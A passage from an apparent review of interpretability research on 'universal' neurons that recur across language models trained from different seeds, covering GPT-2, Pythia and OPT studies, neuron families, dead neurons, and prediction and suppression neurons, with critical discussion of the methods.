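- by the lowest of the neuron's best correlations with each of the other networks, which favours neurons that have a counterpart everywhere;
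- by how accurately a weighted sum of all the neurons in another network predicts the neuron;
- by SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that ranks directions (weighted sums of neurons) instead of single neurons.

The correlations were absolute values, so a neuron that rises whenever another falls also counted as a match. This makes sense for LSTM neurons, whose activations range from −1 to 1. The activations of GPT-2's neurons go only slightly below zero, and Gurnee and colleagues looked only for positive correlations.

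Bau and colleagues removed a neuron by setting its activation to zero for every word before the network produced its translation. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. In an English–Spanish network, removing the top 50 neurons of any of the three neuron rankings lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. Removing only the top five SVCCA directions lowered BLEU by 15 points.

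The neurons that match well across networks are therefore also the ones that translation depends on most. Many of them encode something simple. A word's position in the sentence accounts for 92% of the variance of the neuron with the highest correlation, and the word's identity accounts for 94% of the variance of the neuron with the third highest. Any translation network needs both kinds of information. However, removing a few directions does much more damage, which suggests that the most important shared information is spread over several neurons.

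Some neurons recurred in one network and hardly at all in another. One neuron in an English–Arabic network responded to verb tense. Its best counterparts in the three Spanish networks had correlations of 0.56, 0.36 and 0.22, although those three networks differed from each other only in their training sentences and starting weights. In the networks that copied English, a task that doesn't require recognizing tense, the correlations were 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03 (ignoring the sign).

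### The count in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models from a group at Stanford, which had trained five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on text from web pages. In one copy of each size, they counted the universal neurons, those with an excess correlation above 0.5. They repeated the experiment with Pythia-160M, a model from a different family. The table's counts for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are calculated from the published shares.

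| Model | Layers | MLP neurons | Universal neurons | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The count and percentage for GPT-2 medium do not quite agree, since 1,253 out of 98,304 neurons is 1.27%, while 1.23% would be about 1,210 neurons. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

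GPT-2 small is the outlier. It has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium in absolute terms, with little more than a third as many neurons to choose from. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number may fall as models grow, but they leave the question open because they had only these few models. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M has exactly as many MLP neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third as many universal ones. The two models also differ in their training text, in how they represent a token's position, and in the use of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. (Dravid and colleagues later found a falling share of matches in a much larger range of models.)

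The text used for matching may also affect how many neurons appear to recur. Gurnee and colleagues ran all three models on the Pile, which Pythia was trained on but GPT-2 was not. Two GPT-2 models may respond less alike, or more alike, to kinds of text that were rare in their training data.

### Agreement between partner models, and between layers

A neuron's best correlation was similar in all four partner models. The gap between its highest and lowest values averaged 0.049, but most neurons have only weak matches in every model and so have little room to vary. The gap of 0.105 for universal neurons is more informative. If each run learned its own random selection of features, many neurons would have a near-perfect match in one partner and none in another, and the gap would be far larger. A neuron that recurs in one new run of GPT-2 medium can therefore be expected to recur in most others.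 This was not true of the tense neuron in the translation networks, which were trained on different sentences.

Gurnee and colleagues also recorded, for each layer of one model, which layers of the other models held its neurons' most similar partners. The partners clustered at similar depths. If depth made no difference, only about 4% of the partners in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium would be in the corresponding layer. The architecture doesn't require this clustering, because every MLP layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, and two neighbouring layers could often swap a neuron without much effect on the rest of the network. They take the clustering as evidence that neurons at a given depth specialize in particular computations.

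### What distinguishes universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights and activations of universal neurons with those of other neurons in the same layer and found several related differences.

Universal neurons tend to have a large negative bias. In an invented example, a neuron computes GELU(w·x − 4), where GELU is the smoothed ReLU that GPT-2 uses. For most tokens, w·x lies between −2 and 2, so the input to GELU is well below zero and the activation is almost zero. For the word "river", w·x is 10 and the activation is 6. With a bias of zero, the same neuron would be active on about half of all tokens. A negative bias thus makes a neuron active only when its input contains a strong signal. As expected, universal neurons are active on fewer tokens than their neighbours.

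Their inputs to the nonlinearity also have high skew and kurtosis. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from rare extreme values. For a variable z with mean μ and standard deviation s,

skew = E[(z − μ)³] / s³ and kurtosis = E[(z − μ)⁴] / s⁴

where E stands for the average over all tokens. A bell-shaped distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons have roughly these values. A variable that takes one value on 99% of tokens and a higher value on the remaining 1% has a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98. Gurnee and colleagues expect this pattern from monosemantic neurons, since any single feature is absent from most tokens. Part of the contrast may come from the rotated baseline, which favours sparse neurons.

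Universal neurons also have large weights. GPT-2's training includes weight decay, and a neuron with input weights w_in and output weights w_out adds ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖² to the penalty. Weights this large persist only if they lower the loss enough to offset this penalty. Gurnee and colleagues therefore interpret a large weight norm as a sign that a neuron is important to the model. This sign is indirect, because a rarely active neuron can matter only on the few tokens where it is active, and it may need large weights to have any effect there.

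At the other extreme, some neurons are active on most tokens. In all three models, almost all of these neurons have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.8 (−1 would be exactly opposite). Such a neuron detects a pattern in the residual stream and partly subtracts it. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers and are not universal. Gurnee and colleagues do not fully understand this result.

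### Near-duplicates within one model

The 105 near-duplicates in GPT-2 medium that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text make up about 8% of its 1,253 universal neurons. Since the correlations excluded the marker, these neurons must have qualified as universal through their activity on other tokens. The paper does not describe that activity.

Duplicates are puzzling because one neuron with output weights twice as large could do the work of two. Gurnee and colleagues consider five explanations.

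Weight decay may favour spreading a computation over several neurons, since the penalty grows with the square of each weight. For example, a neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 4 has a penalty of 1 + 16 = 17, while two copies with output weights of length 2 have the same combined effect and a penalty of 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. With a ReLU, however, the single neuron could double its input weights and bias and halve its output weights, which lowers the penalty to 4 + 4 = 8 without changing what it computes. Splitting the neuron after that doesn't lower the penalty further. GELU behaves much like a ReLU away from zero, so weight decay is probably only a weak reason for duplicate neurons in GPT-2.

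Dropout would encourage duplicate neurons if it switched off individual neurons. These GPT-2 models apply it to the output of the MLP layer, after adding up the contributions of all neurons. A duplicate gives little protection there because it writes to the same coordinates as the original. Pythia-160M used no dropout.

Some duplicates could be **leftovers** from earlier in training that no longer serve a purpose but that training has not removed.

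Other neurons may respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rare ones. For example, if two neurons both respond to the word "an", but one also responds to a rare chemical term and the other to a line of code, they will look the same in almost any sample of text.

Finally, the neurons may form an **ensemble**, each estimating the same feature with its own error. If the errors are independent, averaging k such neurons divides the error variance by k.

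Few neurons have nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues count as evidence for rare features and ensembles. This is also consistent with leftovers, whose weights need not be identical either.

GPT-2 small had the highest share of universal neurons, at 4.16% compared with about 1.25% in the other two models. Its neurons also had more similar weights. Because each near-copy counts separately, some of the gap may reflect more copies rather than more shared features. Grouping the copies before counting would settle this, but the paper reports only the ungrouped shares.

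### How the share changes during training

Nandan and colleagues computed excess correlations for the five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of the 400,000 training steps, and averaged the resulting shares across the models.

| Training step | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
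| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Their definition of a universal neuron is slightly looser than that of Gurnee and colleagues because they compare models one pair at a time instead of averaging over four partners. This probably explains part of the difference between their 5.71% and the earlier 4.16% for GPT-2 small. In the table, 5.6% of neurons have an excess correlation between 0.4 and 0.5, but only 3.3% between 0.5 and 0.6. If a neuron's excess correlation varies a little from partner to partner, more neurons will move above the 0.5 threshold than below it, and averaging over four partners removes much of this variation. The studies also used different amounts of text and models from different points in training.

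Most of the growth in the share of universal neurons happened before the first measurement, at step 100,000, although Nandan and colleagues describe the growth as steady. The share rose by 0.82 percentage points over the second quarter of training and by only 0.15 over the third, so their three checkpoints show it leveling off. The Stanford group saved 600 checkpoints per run, which could be used to study the earlier period.

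They also measured persistence, the probability that a neuron that is universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. It was above 80% overall, compared with about 5 or 6% if universality were reassigned at random between checkpoints. It was above 90% in the last two of the 12 layers and lowest in the middle layers. If persistence were exactly 80%, 3.8 of the 4.74 percentage points at step 100,000 would remain at step 200,000, and about a third of the universal neurons at step 200,000 would be new. Some of this turnover must come from neurons close to the threshold, which can cross it after a tiny change.

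### Removing universal neurons from GPT-2

To find out whether universal neurons matter to the model, Nandan and colleagues set their activations to zero and measured how much the loss rose and how much the predictions changed. For the change in predictions they used the KL divergence. If P(x) is the original probability of token x and Q(x) the probability after the removal, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

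averaged over all positions in the text. It is zero if the predictions stay the same. If the removal turned a choice between two tokens from 80% against 20% into an even 50–50, it would be about 0.19.

Nandan and colleagues report that removing all universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all non-universal neurons produced "minimal change" at every checkpoint and in every model. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

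The comparison depends on how many neurons each removal involved, but the paper never gives a number. The methods section refers to "control (non-universal) neurons", the results section to "all non-universal neurons", and the appendix to all non-universal neurons within a layer. If the control removed every non-universal neuron in the model, it removed about 34,760 of the 36,864 neurons after 300,000 steps, or 94%, and left an average of 175 per layer. It would be very surprising if GPT-2 small still worked almost as well. Non-universal neurons are active on more tokens than universal ones, so removing them should disturb the model nearly everywhere. In the translation networks, removing the least-shared 10% of neurons already measurably worsened performance.

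Universal neurons have larger weights, so each should contribute more to the residual stream when it is active. This probably isn't enough to give them a larger combined effect than the non-universal neurons, which outnumber them by about 16.5 to 1. If the neurons' contributions are unrelated, their squared sizes add up, so each universal neuron, despite being active less often, would have to contribute about √16.5, or four times, as much as a non-universal one for the two groups to have an equal effect.

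More plausibly, the control group was much smaller, perhaps the same size as the universal group. In that case, weight norm could explain much of the result. Zeroing 2,100 neurons with large weights removes more from the residual stream than zeroing 2,100 average ones, whether or not the large-weight neurons recur in other models. The paper doesn't include a fair control, which would zero the same number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, matched for weight norm and activation strength.

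A few neurons might also account for most of the damage. Removing the first layer's universal neurons had by far the largest effect. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest weights respond to the marker at the beginning of the text, and attention heads often direct most of their attention to that marker. Disturbing a few of these neurons could disrupt predictions throughout the text. The experiment is evidence that the universal group contains important neurons, but it doesn't establish whether a typical universal neuron matters more than a non-universal neuron of similar size.

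### Models that now offer many seeds

Such studies require someone to train the same model several times, which is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) introduced the largest collection of these repeated training runs and described the earlier ones.

| Collection | Sizes (parameters) | Seeds per size | Saved checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 5 | 600 |
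| MultiBERTs | one size | 25 | 28, for 5 of the runs |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 | 154 |
| Llama-2-7B runs | 7 billion | 10 | 21, not public |

In the PolyPythias, the seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, but every run draws its text from the same collection. Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, were outliers in accuracy and had sudden spikes in their training loss. A count of universal neurons that compares a model with only a few others could be too low if one of them is such a run, so having ten seeds is an advantage.

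No one appears to have published a replication of the neuron counts on the PolyPythias. The closest result is the one Gurnee and colleagues reported for Pythia-160M, which predates the collection. Studies of the new seeds have examined other parts of the models. For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia to ask whether attention heads that help resolve ambiguous words emerge at similar times and places.

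Two studies of the models' outputs help interpret the neuron counts. Van der Wal and colleagues compared different seeds' answers on multiple-choice tests using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of five seeds at each model size. Early in training, the models all learn how often each word occurs, and their predictions become very similar. The predictions diverge as the models start using context, then slowly become more similar again after about 2,000 steps. This second convergence is faster in larger models, while the smallest end up roughly as far apart as they were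 at the start. Predictions are most alike for frequent words and for function words such as "the". For rare words, they can differ more at the end of training than at the beginning.

Models that predict different things on rare words cannot have all the same neurons. Some neurons may therefore lack a match because the models learned different things, and not only because they store the same knowledge differently.

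### Is the neuron the wrong unit?

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the low share of universal neurons is "another piece of evidence" that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most network behaviours. They reason that two models with the same design and training data should learn largely the same things. If individual neurons were the natural units, most should have counterparts in models trained from other seeds, but 95 to 99% do not.

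The count is fairly reliable. It covers three kinds of model, and it varies so little across partner models that another seed is unlikely to change it much. The choice of threshold affects it more, but even at 0.4, almost nine in ten neurons in GPT-2 small fall below the threshold.

This count is weaker evidence about whether neurons are the right unit of analysis. As with the AlexNets, a neuron without a counterpart may still respond cleanly to a feature for which only its own network has a neuron. The count also weights all neurons equally, whereas a behaviour might depend heavily on a few. If the recurring neurons did most of the computation, as Nandan and colleagues believe, single neurons could be the right unit for much of what the model does, even though only a small minority recur. Their removal experiment is too poorly controlled to establish this. The results for translation networks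 are mixed, since shared neurons mattered much more than unshared ones, but shared directions mattered even more.

A low share of matching neurons is evidence against neurons as the unit of analysis only if some other unit, such as directions in the activations or the latents of sparse autoencoders, recurs more often in the same models. Gurnee and colleagues did not test another unit, though they propose repeating the experiment with sparse autoencoder latents. Without that comparison, the low share might mean that models trained from different seeds learned different features.

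Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of different seeds become more alike as models get larger, while Dravid and colleagues found that the share of matching neurons shrinks. If both trends hold in the same models, differences in what the models learned are a less likely explanation for the decline in matching neurons, and the case against single neurons is stronger. But Fehlauer and colleagues compared seeds of models with up to 410 million parameters, whereas Dravid and colleagues matched models from different families with up to 30 billion. Researchers could measure both trends in the PolyPythias.

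## What the recurring neurons in language models respond to

Few of GPT-2's neurons recur across seeds, but most of the ones that recur have a recognizable role. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of these universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families.

### Scoring a label against a neuron's activations

Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as "is in capitals" or "contains a digit". Some labels come from the spelling of the token, others from spaCy, a program that tags words with their part of speech and grammatical role. The test then measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label accounts for:

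score = 1 − [ (1 − β) Var(v | y = 0) + β Var(v | y = 1) ] / Var(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 for tokens with the label and 0 for all others, and β is the share of tokens with the label. The expression in square brackets is the average variance within the two groups. The score is 0 if the label is unrelated to the activation and 1 if the label fully determines it.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the word "river" and 0 on everything else, plus random noise with a variance of 0.1. If "river" makes up 1% of the tokens, the total variance is 5² × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.1 = 0.3475. The label "is the word river" explains all of this variance except the noise, so its score is 1 − 0.1/0.3475, or about 71%.

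Inaccurate labels score much lower. A label that covers "river" and an equal number of unrelated tokens scores about 35%, as does one that covers only half of the occurrences of "river". But a rare second meaning hardly affects the score. If the neuron also had an activation of 5 on a chemical term that makes up 0.01% of the tokens, the label "river" would still score 71%. A label with a high score therefore describes the neuron's main role, but the neuron may not be monosemantic.

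The tests can also find only properties that someone has thought to label. Gurnee and colleagues report that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations, but they don't report a count for each family or how often the same tests succeed on non-universal neurons.

### The families in GPT-2

The table lists the main families. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer of GPT-2 medium is layer 23.

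| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | First two layers | "an" |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Not stated separately | 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one | Layers 4 to 6 | A comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0 to 2 | Various patterns over the text |
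| Syntax | A grammatical property | No particular layers | Negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Topic | A subject, region or language | Not stated | Medical text, places in Japan |

Unigram neurons, which respond to one word, are the most common family. This may be partly because universality is measured by excess correlation, which tends to favour sparse neurons, and unigram neurons are very sparse.

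Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates. Some of these respond similarly to all uses of a word or its letters, while others respond more to some uses than to others. For example, GPT-2 often has four separate tokens for a common word such as "on", with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front. The letters "an" can be a whole word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "gigantism".

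Gurnee and colleagues found previous-token neurons after noticing one that seemed to activate whenever the preceding token contained a comma. They reran the unigram tests with every label moved one token to the right, so that in "Yes, please" the label "contains a comma" falls on "please", and found many more such neurons. MLP layers process each token separately, so these neurons rely on earlier attention layers for information about the previous token. The same information may also reach later layers by other routes, in which case removing one neuron may have little effect even if that neuron normally supplies the information.

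Topic neurons are the hardest to test for because no list of words defines a topic. The researchers used the Pile's record of where each text came from and a set of topics that they labelled by hand after a statistical model extracted them. They found neurons that respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America, and many that are always active on non-English text. They expect that many interpretable neurons remain unclassified.

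### Why unigram and position neurons are surprising

Each token enters the network as its own vector, called an embedding, which already identifies it. A unigram neuron adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream each time its token appears. The network could have learned to include that vector in the token's embedding and used the neuron for something else.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embeddings are too small to store all the information the model needs about each token, so neurons in early layers add more. GPT-2 medium has 50,257 tokens, but each embedding has only 1,024 numbers, so the embeddings cannot all be orthogonal. GPT-2 also uses the same embeddings to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. Changing a token's embedding therefore also changes when the model predicts that token, whereas a neuron can add information about the input without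 this side effect.

Networks trained from different seeds also need not have unigram neurons for the same tokens. The first two layers of GPT-2 medium have 8,192 neurons in total, far too few for each token to have its own. If each network had detectors for 1,000 tokens chosen at random, a given detector would have a counterpart in another network about 2% of the time, and almost never in all four of the other networks. The universal unigram neurons therefore show that training favours some tokens over others, regardless of the seed. Gurnee and colleagues do not report how many unigram neurons have no match, which we would need to know to judge how strongly training favours them.

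Position neurons are similarly puzzling. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes how GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. That vector could have included anything a position neuron adds. The matching experiment may also have missed some position neurons, because it used stretches of 512 tokens and GPT-2 can process 1,024. It would not have detected a neuron that only distinguishes between positions after the 512th.

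### Token detectors in the OPT models

The search for position neurons followed a procedure that Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, so every neuron is either exactly zero or clearly active. For each of more than 5 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and computer code, they recorded only which neurons were active. They loaded one layer at a time, so they could run even the largest model on a single graphics processor.

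This study compared models of different sizes, not different seeds, and did not match individual neurons between them. It therefore shows that some types of neuron recur, but not that any particular neuron does.

Voita and colleagues defined a token detector as a neuron that responds to at most five tokens. It must be active at least 95% of the times each of these tokens occurs, and the tokens must account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, and most of them respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Larger models have more token detectors. Models with at least 13 billion parameters have many in the first layer, while in smaller models the number rises with depth and then falls.

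In the 66-billion-parameter model, the detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers do not. This is consistent with the near-duplicates in GPT-2, since several neurons in the same layer can respond to the same token. Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers for trigram detectors, which respond to sequences of three tokens. The number of sequences covered jumps at 30 billion parameters.

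The researchers also compared each detector's output weights with the vocabulary vectors to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. More than 80% of detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. For example, a neuron that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues argue that the model actively removes the current token because the residual stream starts out representing that token and has to end up representing a prediction of the next one.

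Unigram neurons can remove information about the current token from the residual stream, which embeddings cannot do. The early layers need this information, but it has to disappear later. In models like GPT-2, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens, leaving it in the residual stream would also tend to make the model repeat the token.

Removing what they detect may not be typical of early neurons in newer models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A neuron strengthens what it detects if the two sets of weights point in similar directions, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. The median neuron strengthens what it detects in the early and middle layers and weakens it in the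 last layers of all 12 models. Token detectors in early layers can still suppress their tokens, since a median can hide the behavior of a small group of neurons.

These models also use gated neurons, which multiply two different readings of the residual stream. Their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron can promote a word in one context and suppress it in another.

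### Position neurons in the OPT models

To find position neurons, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

Here fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position p, f is how often it is active overall, and T is the length of each text, 2,048 tokens. A neuron that is active equally often at all positions scores 0, and one that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores log 2, about 0.69. The researchers counted neurons that scored above 0.05. This threshold excludes some neurons that depend entirely on position, such as one active on only the first five tokens of every text, which scores about 0.02.

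In the smaller models, many position neurons switch on and off repeatedly over the course of a text. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten with similar patterns, each shifted relative to the others, which together cover all positions without redundancy. Such a group could recur in a model trained from another seed even if its individual neurons do not. If all ten patterns were shifted by half a step, the group would still cover all positions, but each neuron would match its closest counterpart in the original less well. Gurnee and colleagues found universal position neurons in GPT-2 small, so at least some position neurons recur individually.

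The largest OPT models have no neurons that switch on and off repeatedly, and their position neurons have broader patterns. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on exact position. They also trained two 125-million-parameter models on a smaller dataset, one with position vectors and one without. Both developed position neurons, so these neurons can form without position vectors. Only the model with position vectors developed the repeating on-off patterns, and they appeared late in training, between 150,000 and 300,000 batches.

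### Dead neurons

Some OPT neurons never activated on a sample of more than 20 million tokens. These neurons, which Voita and colleagues call dead, are all in the first half of the network, and larger models have more of them. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons are dead. The 350-million-parameter model has none, perhaps because it applies layer normalization after each attention and MLP block, while the other sizes apply it before.

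Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle simple patterns such as single words, and that large models have more neurons there than they need. They acknowledge that some of the neurons that never activated in their sample may respond to patterns too rare to appear in it. A neuron that activates on average once per 100 million tokens has about an 82% chance of never activating in 20 million.

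*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes another possible cause, a training problem called the "dying ReLU". If a neuron's input to the ReLU is negative for every example, its output is always zero and small changes to its weights make no difference, so gradient descent cannot revive it. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests resetting the weights of dead neurons and gradually introducing the penalty that encourages sparsity as countermeasures.

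The size of a neuron's weights could help separate these explanations. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports many neurons whose weights in one matrix of the MLP layer are less than a thousandth of the average size. Such neurons are probably unused rather than active only on rare words. A similar check on OPT's dead neurons would show how many are unused in this sense.

A dead neuron's activation is always zero, so it has no variance and its correlation with any other neuron is undefined. Dead neurons therefore cannot be matched by correlation, but they still count towards a network's total and so lower the share that can match. If 70% of a layer is dead and a third of the remaining neurons have a match, only 10% of the layer matches. This matters for Dravid and colleagues' results, since several of their comparisons include OPT models.

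GPT-2 has no strictly dead neurons because it uses GELU, defined as

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable is below x. GELU is about −0.16 at x = −1 and −0.004 at x = −3, and keeps approaching zero without reaching it, apart from rounding in the computer. A GPT-2 neuron whose input is always far below zero has practically no effect on the network, but its activation still varies slightly, so its correlations are defined. Because correlation ignores scale, it treats these tiny variations like any others.

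In newer models too, the share of activations that are zero depends heavily on the activation function. *Stochastic activations* reports that in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of activations were exactly zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU. Smooth functions have largely replaced ReLU in language models, but Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, uses the square of the ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) found about 93% zeros in it. Most neurons may each be active on a few tokens, so a high share of zeros does not mean that the neurons are dead.

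### The families in newer models

Several recent studies have found similar neurons in larger models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons that respond to single words in a recent chat model, including one in layer 0 for "Answer". Unigram neurons in GPT-2 also appear in early layers.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) removed neurons from Llama-3 that it had identified as important for particular parts of speech. This changed the part of speech in 22% of cases for nouns and 59% for adjectives, compared with less than 5% when it removed random neurons. The model therefore depends on these neurons as a group, which the variance test on GPT-2's syntax neurons could not show.

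*Language Arithmetics* (2025) looked for language-specific neurons for 21 languages. It found them mostly in the later layers of every model it tested, whereas an earlier study had found them in both early and late layers. Related languages shared many of these neurons. GPT-2's non-English neurons are a cruder version of the same type, probably because its training text was mostly English. None of these three studies matched neurons across seeds, so like the OPT study, they show only that types of neurons recur.

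Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between models from different families. They collected the 20 passages that most activated each matched neuron in Pythia models of increasing size and sorted them into five kinds of text. As the models got larger, code and mathematics became more common among these passages, relative to their share of the test data, while general prose and conversation became less common. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the shift did not come from larger models seeing more code. Neurons without a match showed no such shift. The mix of neuron families in GPT-2 may therefore be partly due to its small size.

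Dravid and colleagues tested how specific a matched neuron can be by using the activation of a JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. The F1 score, which is 1 if a filter selects every JavaScript function and nothing else, was 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, because it responded to other web code too. The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on each selection. Its perplexity on new JavaScript, a measure of prediction error, was 3.02 with the matched neuron's selection and 3.01 with the true JavaScript functions, compared with 3.23 for the unmatched neuron and 3.59 for random selection. Both neurons were hand-picked, so the size of the gap may not be typical of matched and unmatched neurons.

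## What the recurring neurons do to the model's output

A label such as "unigram neuron" describes the text that activates a neuron. The neuron's effect once it is active depends on its output weights, and Gurnee and colleagues also looked for recurring roles in those weights.

### Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

Multiplying a neuron's output weights w_out by the unembedding matrix W_U gives a score for each token, which is roughly the amount that the neuron adds to the token's logit per unit of activation:

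scores = W_U w_out

For example, suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates and the neuron's output weights were (1, 0.5). If the unembedding's row were (2, 1) for "1970" and (−1, 2) for "river", the neuron's score would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 for "1970" and −1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0 for "river". With an activation of 2, the neuron would raise the logit of "1970" by 5 and leave the logit of "river" unchanged.

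Unlike output weights, the scores can be compared across seeds even if the networks' residual streams have different axes, because rotating the stream changes w_out and W_U together and leaves the scores the same.

They only approximate the neuron's effect. They leave out how later layers respond to the neuron, which matters most for neurons early in the network. They also ignore the final layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from treating this rescaling as fixed for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On average, the error was about half the size of the true effect.

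### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

When Gurnee and colleagues ran their automated tests on the token scores of universal neurons, they found three patterns:

- A **prediction neuron** raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. One in GPT-2 medium raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- A **suppression neuron** lowers the logits of such a set. One example lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis.
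- A **partition neuron** divides the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One example raises tokens that begin with a space, which usually start a new word, and lowers the rest.

The shape of the score distribution is enough to detect these types automatically. Skew and kurtosis, which earlier described a neuron's activations over many texts, here describe its scores over the vocabulary. The table gives their values for three invented neurons with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

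| Type | Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 for 350 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.007 | 11.8 | 141 |
| Suppression | −1 for 350 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.007 | −11.8 | 141 |
| Partition | 1 for half of the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

High kurtosis identifies neurons that strongly affect a few tokens, and the sign of the skew distinguishes prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Variance identifies partition neurons. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium belong to one of these three types.

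This classification assumes that an active neuron has a positive activation, which is nearly always true in GPT-2 but not in models with gated neurons.

### The same order of roles in five seeds

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for all neurons in the five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons become more common with depth from about the midpoint of the network until the very end, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. The pattern was nearly the same in all five seeds.

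GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, which could have produced the pattern. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate matrices, and got much the same result. This shows that the pattern holds across model sizes and architectures, but it doesn't test the effect of changing only the seed.

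Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumbered them after that. This order recurred across models, but the numbers of both types varied widely. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

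*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applied the classification to models that run the same block of layers several times. Most of these models have their prediction and suppression neurons in the final layers, which run only once, but Ouro has them in the repeated block.

The five GPT-2 seeds provide the strongest evidence of recurrence for any role, but they show that the distribution of neuron types recurs, which doesn't mean that individual neurons do. The distribution includes every neuron, whether or not it has a match in another seed. Two models could each have a neuron that suppresses open parentheses, one active after function names in code and the other after people's names. These neurons would have the same role and almost identical token scores, but their activations would hardly correlate. The evidence that individual prediction neurons recur, such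 as the one for years, comes from matching their activations across seeds, which the researchers did before examining their scores.

### Why a model would suppress a likely token

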